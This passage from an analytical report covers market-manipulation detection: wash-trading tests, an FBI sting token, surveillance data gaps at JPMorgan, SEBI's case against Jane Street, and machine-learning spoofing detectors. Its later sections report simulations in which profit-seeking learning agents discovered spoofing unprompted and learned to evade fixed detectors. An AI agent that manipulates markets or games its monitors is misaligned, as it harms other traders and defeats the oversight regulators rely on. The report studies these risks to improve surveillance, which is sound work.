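Even the two successful tests were easier to pass than they would be in practice, because Aloosh and Li had already separated the self-matches from the other trades. In the full data, the self-matches are 2.1% of trades, so they can change the frequency of any first digit by at most 2.1 percentage points. Such tests are better suited to detecting an exchange that fakes much of its volume than one with a few wash traders. Aloosh and Li also stress that the tests describe groups of trades and cannot show that any single trade is fake.

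Another weakness of the comparison is that traders on Mt. Gox could open several accounts, so some of the "other" trades may have been wash trades between two accounts with one owner. Aloosh and Li searched for these by looking for groups whose positions had not changed, but found few.

More detailed records can narrow an initial list of suspected cases. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes), applied three further checks to cases that already looked like wash trading. The checks produced strong evidence in 1,014 cases, or 31%. The others may include wash trades that the checks missed, but an investigator acting on the initial list alone would have had weak evidence in most cases.

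### The token that the FBI created

The FBI had a cryptocurrency company and a token created, both called NexFundAI, so that it could become a customer of firms that sold trading services. People posing as the token's promoters then approached those firms. In October 2024, prosecutors announced charges against 18 people and companies in the wider investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation*.

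Prosecutors accused three of the firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, of wash trading NexFundAI or conspiring to do so. They said a CLS employee had explained that the firm's algorithm "basically does self-trades" and that this was "very hard to track". MyTrade's clients could use a dashboard to choose how much fake volume they wanted each day. A fourth firm, Gotbit, allegedly kept spreadsheets comparing "Created Volume" with "Market Volume".

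The authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had been wash trading about 60 tokens. By the time of the announcement, four defendants had pleaded guilty and MyTrade's founder had agreed to do so. The others had not yet gone to trial.

Operations like this can supply confirmed examples of fake trades, which the Polymarket researchers lacked, because the people running them ordered those trades in their own token. Records like Gotbit's could provide many more examples. Researchers could then measure how many of these trades each detector catches, but they would still need a separate set of honest trades to measure false alarms.

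### When separate owners run the same model

These methods look for a common owner or a shared plan behind several accounts. If a thousand strangers each gave their money to a copy of one trading model, their accounts would not share a name, bank account or source of money. Self-match prevention would not block trades between the copies, and each trade would move shares from one owner to another.

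The trading graph would probably look ordinary too. Copies that read the same data will often be on the same side of the market, so they will trade mainly with other traders rather than each other. They would have no need to invent volume, so the size screens would have nothing to detect. An honest agent could even fail the round-size test if it calculated each order as a percentage of its customer's balance.

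Some of the remaining clues would become misleading. If the copies run on one company's servers, thousands of unrelated customers may appear to share an internet address. Their orders would also arrive together whenever news broke, even if nobody had coordinated them. To allow for this, an analyst would need to know which accounts use the same model, but the Consolidated Audit Trail does not record that.

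The division of work in the Milrud case would still be informative. His layering account took risks for almost no profit, and its orders made sense only because another account gained from them. An analyst could look for the same pattern among AI agents by asking whether each account's orders would be worth placing without the others. This test does not depend on who owns the accounts, but it requires a good estimate of how each agent would have traded alone.

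## Why installed surveillance systems missed manipulation, 2016-2026

The detectors described so far can check only the orders they receive. Between 2014 and 2021, JPMorgan's surveillance software failed to receive billions of messages in which clients placed, changed or cancelled orders.

### Orders that never reached the software

Some large trading firms have sponsored access, which lets them send orders to an exchange in a bank's name without going through the bank's systems. The bank still has to watch those orders for abuse, so it needs a copy of them from the exchange.

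In May 2024 the CFTC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $200 million for failing to load some trading data into its surveillance tools (CFTC, 2024). The worst gap was on one American derivatives exchange, where the bank said most of the missing messages came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access. *J.P. Morgan Securities Fine*, a summary of the CFTC's order by the surveillance software company SteelEye, puts the missing share on that exchange at over 99% and the number of affected venues worldwide at 30 or more.

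JPMorgan checked some of its surveillance data for completeness every quarter, but it left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that a "golden source" needed no testing. The fault was in how the bank had connected those feeds to its own software. Comparing the number of messages an exchange sent with the number the software loaded would have exposed it. For example, if an exchange sends five million messages in a day and the software loads 40,000, the bank can tell that data is missing without understanding any of the orders.

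JPMorgan discovered the surveillance gaps in 2021 while connecting a new exchange. It told its regulators promptly and then found more gaps, according to *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million*, a notice from Davis Polk, the bank's lawyers. Two banking regulators had already fined JPMorgan $250 million and $98.2 million in March 2024, according to a CFTC statement. The CFTC let the bank count $100 million of those payments towards its own penalty, so JPMorgan paid about $448 million in total.

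The largest gap had existed for about six years when JPMorgan paid its record spoofing settlement in 2020, and it lasted into 2021. The CFTC penalised poor supervision and did not accuse the three trading firms of manipulation, so the penalty does not measure how much abuse the bank missed. The exchange could still watch its own order book, but the broker's check on those clients had almost entirely disappeared.

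### Alerts that did not work

British firms that suspect market abuse must send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's markets regulator. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) described three unnamed firms whose software had failed to raise the alerts that lead to STORs.

The first firm had bought a system to detect insider dealing (trading on confidential information). Its alert required both a large price move and a news story, but nobody had switched on the news feed, so the system raised no insider-dealing alerts for over three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

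The second firm wrote its own alert to flag corporate bond trades made shortly before a large price move. Because of a coding mistake, the alert worked only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, the software raised no alert unless the firm traded the same bond on Wednesday. The mistake made little difference for frequently traded bonds, but it could hide insider dealing in rarely traded ones.

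This mistake was harder to notice because the alert still caught real cases, some of which led to STORs. The firm discovered it only after its trading desk reported a suspicion and compliance staff could not find a matching alert. The third firm's failure resembled JPMorgan's. For several years its surveillance missed the orders that some clients sent directly to one exchange, while alerts about other orders made the system appear to be working.

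The number of STORs a firm files is therefore weak evidence of how well it watches its clients. A fall in filings might mean that clients are behaving better or that a data feed has broken. A missing report can be more informative, as it was for the first firm, but only if the regulator has found the trading some other way.

In 2023 the FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested their alerts for front-running (trading ahead of a client's order). Most ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on calibration, which means adjusting thresholds such as the size of price move that triggers an alert. Adjusting thresholds would not have fixed any of the three failures above.

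A better test is to put an invented suspicious trade into the original data feed and check whether it triggers an alert. That would have exposed the missing news feed and the missing orders. It would have caught the coding mistake only if the test had included a rarely traded bond. The FCA had already taken action against three firms and three individuals over surveillance failings in 2022, according to JD Supra's *Market abuse surveillance*.

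### Ten thousand false alerts

A detector with complete data and correct code can still bury its analysts in work. Suppose it checks 10 million order sequences, each a short run of orders from one trader, and 100 of them are manipulative. Its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 0.1%:

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 112 is genuine. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 3,400 hours, or one working day for about 420 analysts. The table compares this detector with three possible improvements.

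| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine alerts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 1 in 2 |

Catching every manipulative sequence barely changes the analysts' workload. A stricter threshold helps them much more, but the one in the third row misses 40 of the 100 manipulative sequences. For half the alerts to be genuine without losing any detections, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest sequence in 111,000.

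Analysts can save time by grouping alerts by trader. A persistent spoofer like Michael Coscia, who placed hundreds of thousands of large orders, should trigger many alerts quickly. But false alarms also cluster by trader. A legitimate market maker may have among the most alerts of any trader every day, and an analyst who has closed 200 of them may not look closely at the next one.

A second test can also reduce the number of false alerts. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of them, 10,000 would become 100. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Two tests based on frequent cancellations would tend to flag the same market makers.

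### The case against Jane Street

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) was slow to act against Jane Street, an American trading firm, because the firm's trades were hard to interpret when they were spread across shares, futures and options. The exchange had the records and the trades were enormous, so missing data and false alerts do not explain the delay.

SEBI began examining Jane Street's trading in April 2024, after the press covered a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret trading strategy. A court hearing had revealed that the strategy involved India. On 3 July 2025, SEBI issued an interim order temporarily barring four Jane Street companies from the market, which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) circulated to its members (NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

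The case centres on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and on options whose value depends on it. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. SEBI examined 17 January 2024 most closely. It was an expiry day, when that week's options pay out according to where the index closes.

| | Morning, 9:15 to 11:46 | Afternoon, 11:49 to 15:30 |
|:---|:---|:---|
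| Bank shares and futures on them | Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | It sold almost all of them |
| Bank Nifty options | It bought puts and sold calls, a bet on a fall equivalent to 321 billion rupees of shares | It closed some of the bet and let the rest expire at a profit |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, making puts cheaper while Jane Street was buying them and calls more expensive while it was selling them. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down. Jane Street made 7.3 billion rupees in Bank Nifty options that day, or about $87 million at the July 2025 exchange rate.

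A trader could profit this way because the smaller market sets the price in the larger one. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was worth 353 times as much as trading in the 12 shares, after SEBI adjusted for how far each option moves with the index. Most options traders relied on an index they had no part in setting. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

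SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It alleges that on three other days Jane Street traded heavily near the close to move the final index level in favour of its options. SEBI had started from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, so the large profits on these days are unsurprising. SEBI also stressed that profits alone are not a sign of wrongdoing.

### Did the purchases move the index?

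SEBI measured the pressure on prices by comparing each trade's price with the previous trade's and adding up the differences separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. In ICICI Bank's shares, Jane Street's morning total was +1,652.85 rupees and the rest of the market's was −1,659.30. The two totals add up to the actual change in the share price, a fall of 6.45 rupees.

These totals exaggerate the effect, since Jane Street's is larger than the share price of about 990 rupees. Suppose the best bid is 987.70 and the best ask is 987.75, and each time someone sells at the bid, another trader then buys at the ask. Each purchase adds 0.05 rupees to the buyer's total, so after 1,000 rounds it is +50 rupees, even though the bid and ask have not changed. The measure shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not how far the shares would have fallen without its buying.

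The evidence from the first eight minutes is more persuasive. Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of shares in six major banks and futures on those shares, and the index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because the index had opened 3% below the previous day's close.

### Why each market looked innocent alone

Someone watching only the shares would have seen a large buyer that often lost money, while the options alone would have shown a trader who correctly predicted that the index would fall. On the 18 days, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees in Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion in the underlying shares and futures, so an alert based on profits in the share market would not have flagged the trading.

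The trading was also divided between companies. Foreign funds in India are not allowed to buy and sell the same shares within a day, so a Jane Street company registered in India did those trades. The group's companies in Singapore and Hong Kong took large positions in futures and options. SEBI first linked the accounts through the janestreet.com domain in the companies' account-opening details.

In February 2025 NSE, acting on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to stop trading in this pattern. SEBI alleges that on 15 May the firm bought heavily before the close to raise a different index, the Nifty 50, while holding options that gained from the rise. This time it bought futures instead of shares, so an alert triggered only by large share purchases would have missed it.

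### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street has defended its trading as arbitrage, buying in the cheaper of two linked markets and selling in the more expensive one. It denied manipulation again before an Indian tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

The direction of the trades fits the arbitrage explanation. If option prices imply a higher index level than share prices do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and bets on a fall through options, as Jane Street did. If the options expire that afternoon, the arbitrageur also has a reason to sell the shares the same day.

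SEBI argued that the share trades made no economic sense on their own, and cited a Supreme Court ruling that deliberately trading at a loss is not genuine trading. That argument is weak against an arbitrageur, who expects to lose on one side of many trades and gain more on the other. The relative size of the positions is much stronger evidence. Arbitrage requires positions of roughly equal size, but the options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. Arbitrage could explain only about a seventh of the options position, and the rest was a bet that the index would fall.

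Such a bet can be legal. It is unclear whether Jane Street bought the shares to get better prices for the bet. One way to find out would be to compare share and option prices just before each purchase. If the gap between them was already wide enough to profit from, an honest arbitrageur might have made the same purchase.

Other analysts had already examined much of this trading. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports Jane Street's account of two surveillance reports from late 2024, one by NSE and one by a SEBI department. The firm says both covered January 2023 to April 2024 and found no evidence of manipulation. That period includes 12 of the 21 days in SEBI's case, among them 17 January. If the firm's account is right, either the analysts missed the pattern or the evidence is more ambiguous than SEBI's order suggests.

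### Where the case stood in late 2026

SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years. SEBI lifted its ban on Jane Street after the firm deposited the money in an escrow account, but it told the exchanges to keep monitoring the firm until the investigation ends, according to NSE.

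Since then the two sides have mostly argued about documents. Jane Street wants order logs showing the time, price, quantity and other party for each trade. SEBI says it has already supplied the material it relied on, and that the other parties' identities are irrelevant because it does not allege that Jane Street colluded with them. The Securities Appellate Tribunal finished hearing this dispute on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

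That decision will not settle whether Jane Street manipulated the index. SEBI told the tribunal in October that it was still investigating and that the firm had never replied to the interim order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

### Watching several markets together

In June 2026, *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) reported calls for firms to look for abuse across instruments and venues, possibly with help from AI. In September, SEBI acted against two related firms that it accused of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller, less traded stocks (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). A trader with less money than Jane Street can move the prices of such thinly traded stocks.

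A cross-market detector first has to link the accounts that one trader controls. It then converts their positions into a common unit so it can estimate how a price change would affect their combined value. On 17 January, a 1% fall in the index would have cost Jane Street about 0.4 billion rupees on its shares and futures and earned it about 3.2 billion on its options. The detector could raise an alert when a trader dominates a small market while holding a much larger opposite position in a linked one.

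Such an alert shows a motive that many honest traders would have by accident. Checking many pairs also turns up coincidences, as it does in the search for linked accounts, and 200 linked products make 19,900 pairs.

The records are often incomplete as well. In a similar American scheme, the Consolidated Audit Trail would miss the futures trades.

### What gets worse with more agents

AI agents that can trade cheaply in many places would make missing data more likely, because each new venue usually needs another data feed. If every feed has a 2% chance of failing unnoticed, a firm with 10 feeds has an 18% chance of at least one hidden gap, and a firm with 50 has a 64% chance. Comparing message totals every day would cost little and catch many of these gaps.

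False alerts would grow with the number of orders. If agents produced ten times as many honest order sequences and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the detector in the earlier example would raise about 100,000 false alerts for the same 90 true ones. An alert designed around human habits might raise even more, because an agent can change its orders every few seconds all day without manipulating the market.

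The divided view of the market is the hardest problem to fix. Jane Street needed several companies and a lot of money to trade on the scale that SEBI described. An agent could spread smaller trades across several brokers and linked products at little extra cost. If the agent learned from its total profit, it could also discover that losing money in one market increased its profit in another, even if no one had asked it to manipulate a price.

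## Detectors that learn and manipulation that is learned, 2017-2026

The six filters that Brogaard and colleagues ran on Canadian stocks are conditions people wrote after reading court cases. A machine-learning detector learns its own conditions from examples. It can find combinations that no analyst would think to write, but someone must first label the examples as manipulation or honest trading. Trading programs can also learn from results, and in simulations some have learned to spoof without being told to deceive.

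### How a detector learns from examples

Training starts with a record of orders cut into short sequences, each from one trader. A programmer chooses the features, the facts about each order that the software receives, such as size or distance from the best price. Each sequence also needs a label, manipulative or honest. The software, often a neural network, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, compares the score with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

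After many rounds of training, the programmer sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alert, and finally counts the detector's errors on sequences held back from training. A detector that had merely memorised its training examples would look perfect if it were tested on them.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a spoofing detector in a simulated market because public market data do not identify traders. The simulation had 1,010 honest traders of three kinds and one program written to spoof. Splitting each trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions produced 2.6 million examples, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. A detector that labeled every example honest would have been right 96.8% of the time but caught no spoofing, so Byrd repeated the spoofing examples during training to give them more weight.

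The final test used a fifth of the examples, about 16,900 spoofing sequences and 505,000 honest ones. Byrd gave one type of network different features to find out which mattered.

| Features | Spoofing sequences missed | Honest sequences flagged |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Order size | 92% | 0% |
| Distance from the best price | 42% | 58% |
| Buy or sell | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| New order or cancellation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
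| Buy or sell, and new order or cancellation | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Order size alone was nearly useless for detecting spoofing in Byrd's tests, although it had been strong evidence at Michael Coscia's trial. The sequence of actions mattered much more. A trader who buys, posts several bids, sells and then cancels the bids may be spoofing, while the same actions in a different order can be innocent. The network Byrd chose as the final detector missed one spoofing sequence and flagged 36 honest ones.

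That error rate is lower than anyone should expect in a real market. All the spoofing examples came from versions of one program, and Byrd labelled every sequence from that program as spoofing, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the program. Byrd also shuffled the sequences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test sequences were new but came from the same manipulators as the training sequences.

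The honest traders were also easy cases, because the simulation had no separate class of market makers. When Nandi and colleagues tested a trained detector, it sometimes flagged honest market makers. Even Byrd's tiny false alarm rate would produce about 700 false alerts in ten million honest sequences.

### Why prosecuted cases make poor labels

The most trustworthy labels for real markets come from enforcement. Nandi and colleagues note that Do and Putniņš used prosecuted cases to study detection. Byrd describes a similar Chinese project, in which researchers obtained data from regulators after publicised cases and trained software to identify the days when manipulation had occurred.

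These labels are good evidence of what detected manipulation looked like. Suppose a market has 100 manipulative episodes, and older methods led to the prosecution of 60, all fast spoofing with large orders. The other 40 are slow layering by hand, which the training data wrongly label as honest. A new detector that catches 57 of the 60 and none of the 40 would have a published detection rate of 95% but a true rate of 57%. If a better detector also caught ten of the slow episodes, the test would count them as false alarms.

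*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests a detector on dates from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified instead of clean. This avoids assuming that no manipulation occurred on those other days, but it also means that nobody can calculate the detector's actual false alarm rate from the comparison.

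Enforcement labels also arrive late. JPMorgan traders spoofed from 2008 to 2016, but the bank did not settle until 2020. A detector trained on such cases learns how people traded several years earlier, before many of today's trading programs existed.

Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of examples by making their own. According to Byrd, one team inserted artificial spoofing sequences into historical data for four stocks and detected them successfully. But spoofing works only through other traders' reactions, and the traders in a historical record cannot react to inserted orders. Byrd therefore chose a full simulation, although the reactions in it are only as realistic as the simulated traders.

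Another option is to have experts define manipulation and label the data accordingly. Researchers with private data from a Brazilian broker did this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about each trader's orders. Brogaard and colleagues' filters could also supply labels, but a network trained on those labels would learn to ignore the hand-placed layering that the filters miss.

A more sophisticated algorithm cannot correct bad labels. Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia (2024), in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, applied k-nearest neighbours to real order books. This method gives each new case the most common label among the known cases most similar to it. If a new tactic resembles market making more than it resembles any known spoofing, the method will label it market making.

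Missing features cause similar trouble. In another experiment that Byrd describes, a neural network that received only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a trader drives up a price and then sells, but not spoofing, because its data did not include the cancelled orders.

### Estimating how easily a book can be moved

Fabre and Challet (2025) used data on individual orders to estimate how easily a given order book can be moved, which avoided the need for a list of offenders. An analyst can use such an estimate to find large orders that arrived when they would have moved the price most, then check whether the same trader stood to gain on the other side of the market.

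A detector of this type could reveal a tactic that no court has considered, but it identifies opportunities for manipulation rather than offences. An honest investor may unknowingly place a large order at a fragile moment, so the detector would still need evidence about what the trader did next.

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas show how much the reaction varies between stocks. They used Nasdaq data from April 2023, and called a book buy-heavy when the imbalance at the best prices was above one third and sell-heavy when it was below minus one third. For each state, they measured how often buyers sent market orders and the average size of those orders. Multiplying the two gives the number of shares bought per second.

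| Stock | Buy orders per second: sell-heavy book | Buy orders per second: buy-heavy book | Shares bought per second: sell-heavy book | Shares bought per second: buy-heavy book |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 0.060 | 0.525 | 9 | 33 |
| Amazon | 0.067 | 0.447 | 14 | 28 |
| Cisco | 0.008 | 0.101 | 1 | 11 |
| Intel | 0.014 | 0.138 | 3 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 0.297 | 0.461 | 21 | 10 |
| Tesla | 0.532 | 0.773 | 70 | 21 |

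Buyers of Apple and Cisco sent roughly nine to thirteen times as many orders when the book was buy-heavy. In Tesla the increase was less than half. Buyers of Tesla and Microsoft also sent much smaller orders in a buy-heavy book, so they bought fewer shares per second than in a sell-heavy one. A detector that counts orders would therefore rank these stocks differently from one that counts shares.

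As with the imbalance regressions, these patterns do not prove that a misleading order would produce the same reaction.

### A trader that discovered spoofing

In earlier simulations, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman found that spoofing works because other traders learn from the order book. Byrd's results fit that explanation. When the hand-written spoofer was active, the ten simulated traders that predicted prices from the book lost money. The thousand that ignored the book did slightly better than before, probably because the book-readers could no longer exploit them.

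Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. At each step it could buy immediately, post a bid slightly below the current price, cancel or replace its bids, sell what it held, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. None of the actions was manipulative on its own, and Byrd did not steer the agent towards any particular combination of them.

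After ten simulated days of practice, the agent made average profits of $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids. Most of this came from the traders that read the order book. Its trading scored an average of 0.755 on the spoofing detector, compared with 0.842 for a fixed program that spoofed deliberately. An otherwise similar agent that could not post or cancel bids made about $400 a day and scored practically zero on the detector.

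This is good evidence that a learning agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof when spoofing is profitable. It also shows that a detector trained on a hand-written spoofer can recognise a learned one, at least in the same simulation. However, the market was unusually favourable to the agent. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while those of the traders it exploited took at least 21 millionths. Those traders also kept following the same fixed rules, however much they lost.

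### Using the detector to discourage spoofing

Byrd next used the detector as a guide during training. In one version, the agent's reward for a profitable trade shrank as the detector's score rose:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A $100 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as only $10. In the other version, the software scored each possible action before the agent took it and made the suspicious ones less likely. The table shows average results per simulated day. The unguided agent's figures are for the largest bids Byrd tested.

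| Trader | Detector score | Trader's profit | Result for traders that read the book |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest fixed program | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learning agent, adjusted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learning agent, adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concluded that the guided agents had learned to make good profits without spoofing. Their low scores support this, and they avoided the unguided agent's rare but enormous losses. But they still earned around 40 times as much as the honest program, and the traders that read the book lost about 50 times as much as they did against that program. The traders that ignored the book gained on average, as they had when the original agent was spoofing.

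Some of the extra profit may have come from legitimate use of waiting orders, which the honest program did not post. The figures are also consistent with milder manipulation, or a kind the detector did not recognise. Byrd defined spoofing as a high detector score, so the score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises. Measuring losses to other traders would be a useful second check because it does not depend on the same labels.

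### Would an algorithm learn this on Nasdaq?

Cartea and colleagues studied the question without choosing a particular learning algorithm. They modelled a market maker whose software can post small or large orders on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing. The model rewards profit and penalises holding a large position. They classed a large order as spoofing if an order on the opposite side followed at the next step, then worked out when the most profitable strategy would include spoofing.

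The main conditions are that a waiting sell order must be more likely to trade than a waiting buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. A trader who can tilt the book toward one side can then make their order on the other side more likely to trade. If these conditions hold, there is always some level of risk tolerance at which the best strategy includes spoofing.

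To test this, the researchers placed hypothetical one-share orders at the back of the queue in the Nasdaq records and checked whether they would have traded. All six stocks met the conditions, whether the software acted every half second, every second or every five seconds.

Spoofing was not always the best strategy. A market maker who strongly dislikes holding a large position avoids spoofing, because somebody might trade with the large spoof order. Spoofing also becomes less attractive as the spread narrows, because the market maker earns less from a waiting order.

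The result also depends on whether the large order tilts the book, which the basic model assumes it always does. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, most of the stocks still met the conditions if the order tilted the book between half and four-fifths of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to do so at least 80% to 96% of the time, depending on how often the software acted.

The order data in this research were real, but the strategy and its effects were calculated, and no algorithm traded on Nasdaq. The calculation also assumes that the software finds the best possible strategy, which real learning agents often fail to do.

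In the Amazon example, spoofing was worthwhile only when the market maker was better off if the large order traded. The market maker could then sell those shares quickly at a profit in the tilted order book. The American ban on spoofing in futures requires an intention to cancel before execution, so it would not fit this behaviour well. Brogaard and colleagues' first filter would also miss it whenever the large order traded, because the filter covers only cancelled orders.

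### When learning fails

Noise can hide a profitable strategy from a learning agent. In July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a simulated market with no order book. Each trade moved the price permanently according to a formula:

price change = θ × (trade size)^δ

With δ, the exponent on trade size, set at 0.1, a trade ten times as large moved the price only about 26% more. The price effects of buying and selling the same total amount in trades of different sizes therefore do not cancel out, so a trader can start and finish with no position and still expect a profit purely from moving the price.

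The reinforcement-learning agent received only the time, its own position and the price, not this formula. After 500 practice rounds, the researchers ran its strategy 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility, a measure of how much prices move at random.

At the two lower levels, which were about a sixth and an eighth of the highest, the agent made a small profit that was unlikely to be due to chance. At the highest level, the realistic one based on Microsoft's share price, its profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the formula made no statistically significant profit at that level.

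This is only slightly reassuring about live markets. The agent's average profit at high volatility was still positive, but it was too small to distinguish from luck in 1,000 attempts, and a program that trades all day might make many more.

The researchers also compared the agent with a method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from data. With 500 simulated executions to learn from, that method lost money on average at every level of volatility. With 5,000, it beat the agent at the lowest level but not at the middle one. So software may be able to find a way to exploit a market even if the trader using it doesn't understand how the market responds to orders.

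The training reward makes this weaker evidence of unprompted discovery than Byrd's experiment. The reward added the value of each purchase instead of subtracting its cost, so buying increased it at every step until the agent had to sell at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the reward determined the direction of trading. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought later.

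Earlier work gave software even more help. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof, but its model already included the manipulative actions. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects strategies, in an artificial market with trend-following traders. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump pattern.

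The experiments make it plausible that trading programs can learn manipulation wherever a market rewards it enough for the program to detect the gain. They do not show how often this happens, because none of them recorded a live trading program learning to manipulate.

### Retraining, secrecy and varied detectors

Wang and Wellman showed in a 2020 simulation that a manipulator trained against a fixed detector can learn to avoid it. Surveillance teams therefore need to retrain their detectors on newly labeled cases. If analysts label only the cases that the current detector flags, the next version will learn mostly from cases the current one could already catch.

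Analysts could break this cycle by also examining trading that raised no alert. A purely random sample would be inefficient. If 100 sequences out of ten million are manipulative, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including one. Analysts could instead estimate how easily the order book could be moved at each moment and sample from the most vulnerable moments. If the most vulnerable 1% of moments contained half the manipulation, a sample of 10,000 sequences from them would include about five manipulative ones.

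Older examples should stay in the training data, because a detector trained only on the latest cases could stop recognising tactics that manipulators have abandoned but might take up again.

Secrecy makes a detector harder to train against, but honest firms need a way to test their own agents. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require that firms use a group of detectors when they train trading agents. If a regulator then used the same detectors for surveillance, a low score would no longer be good evidence of honest trading, because firms would have trained their agents to get one. A regulator could give firms one set of detectors and keep another secret. It could also publish the secret set's error rates without revealing the features or thresholds.

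Secrecy will not last indefinitely. Whenever a broker questions one order pattern and ignores another, the trader learns something about what triggers an alert.

Using several detectors helps only if they miss different cases. If two detectors each miss 10% of manipulation and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If both were trained on the same prosecuted cases, they could easily miss the same 10%. Raising an alert whenever either detector flags something also adds up their false alarms.

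One detector might compare order sequences with known cases, while another might look for unexplained harm to other traders. Cartea and colleagues suggest a third signal, the volatility of the microprice (a midpoint weighted by the quantities at the best bid and ask), which spoofing should increase. But they add that it is unclear how to establish what the volatility would have been without spoofing.

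### AI surveillance tools by December 2026

South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service announced on 20 August 2026 that it had developed and deployed AI surveillance for crypto markets, according to Faridi (2026) in *South Korea Deploys AI Enabled System To Detect Crypto Market Manipulation*. The system combines generative AI with machine-learning algorithms to look for unfair trading in real time across thousands of tokens.

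American and British regulators described earlier stages of work. CFTC chairman Michael Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported that in October the FCA was considering AI agents to help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence. Human specialists would still make the difficult judgements. Such agents could shorten the queue of alerts, but they would also need to search the trading data to find manipulation that had raised no alert.

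JPMorgan also deployed a learning detector, a patented method for finding anomalies in streaming data, to flag inappropriate trading, according to *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*. The method relied on private behavioural data of a kind that outside researchers rarely obtain.

These announcements are evidence that institutions want such tools, but they do not establish how well the tools work. The CFTC has credited data analysis with helping it bring its three largest spoofing cases, but a list of successes omits missed cases and false alarms. A useful test of the Korean system would report how often it misses manipulation and how often it raises false alarms, using people whose trading was not part of its training data. It would also compare the system with the simpler alerts it replaced, on the same data.

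Davis reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (4 December 2026) that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Software that searches messages could have saved investigators many hours on the Nasdaq dealers' recordings or the JPMorgan traders' chats, but learning agents may leave no messages to search.

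## Trading agents that coordinate without communicating, 2020-2026

In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide through telephone calls and refusals to trade. In simulations, learning agents have reached a similar result by reacting to past prices, without exchanging messages.

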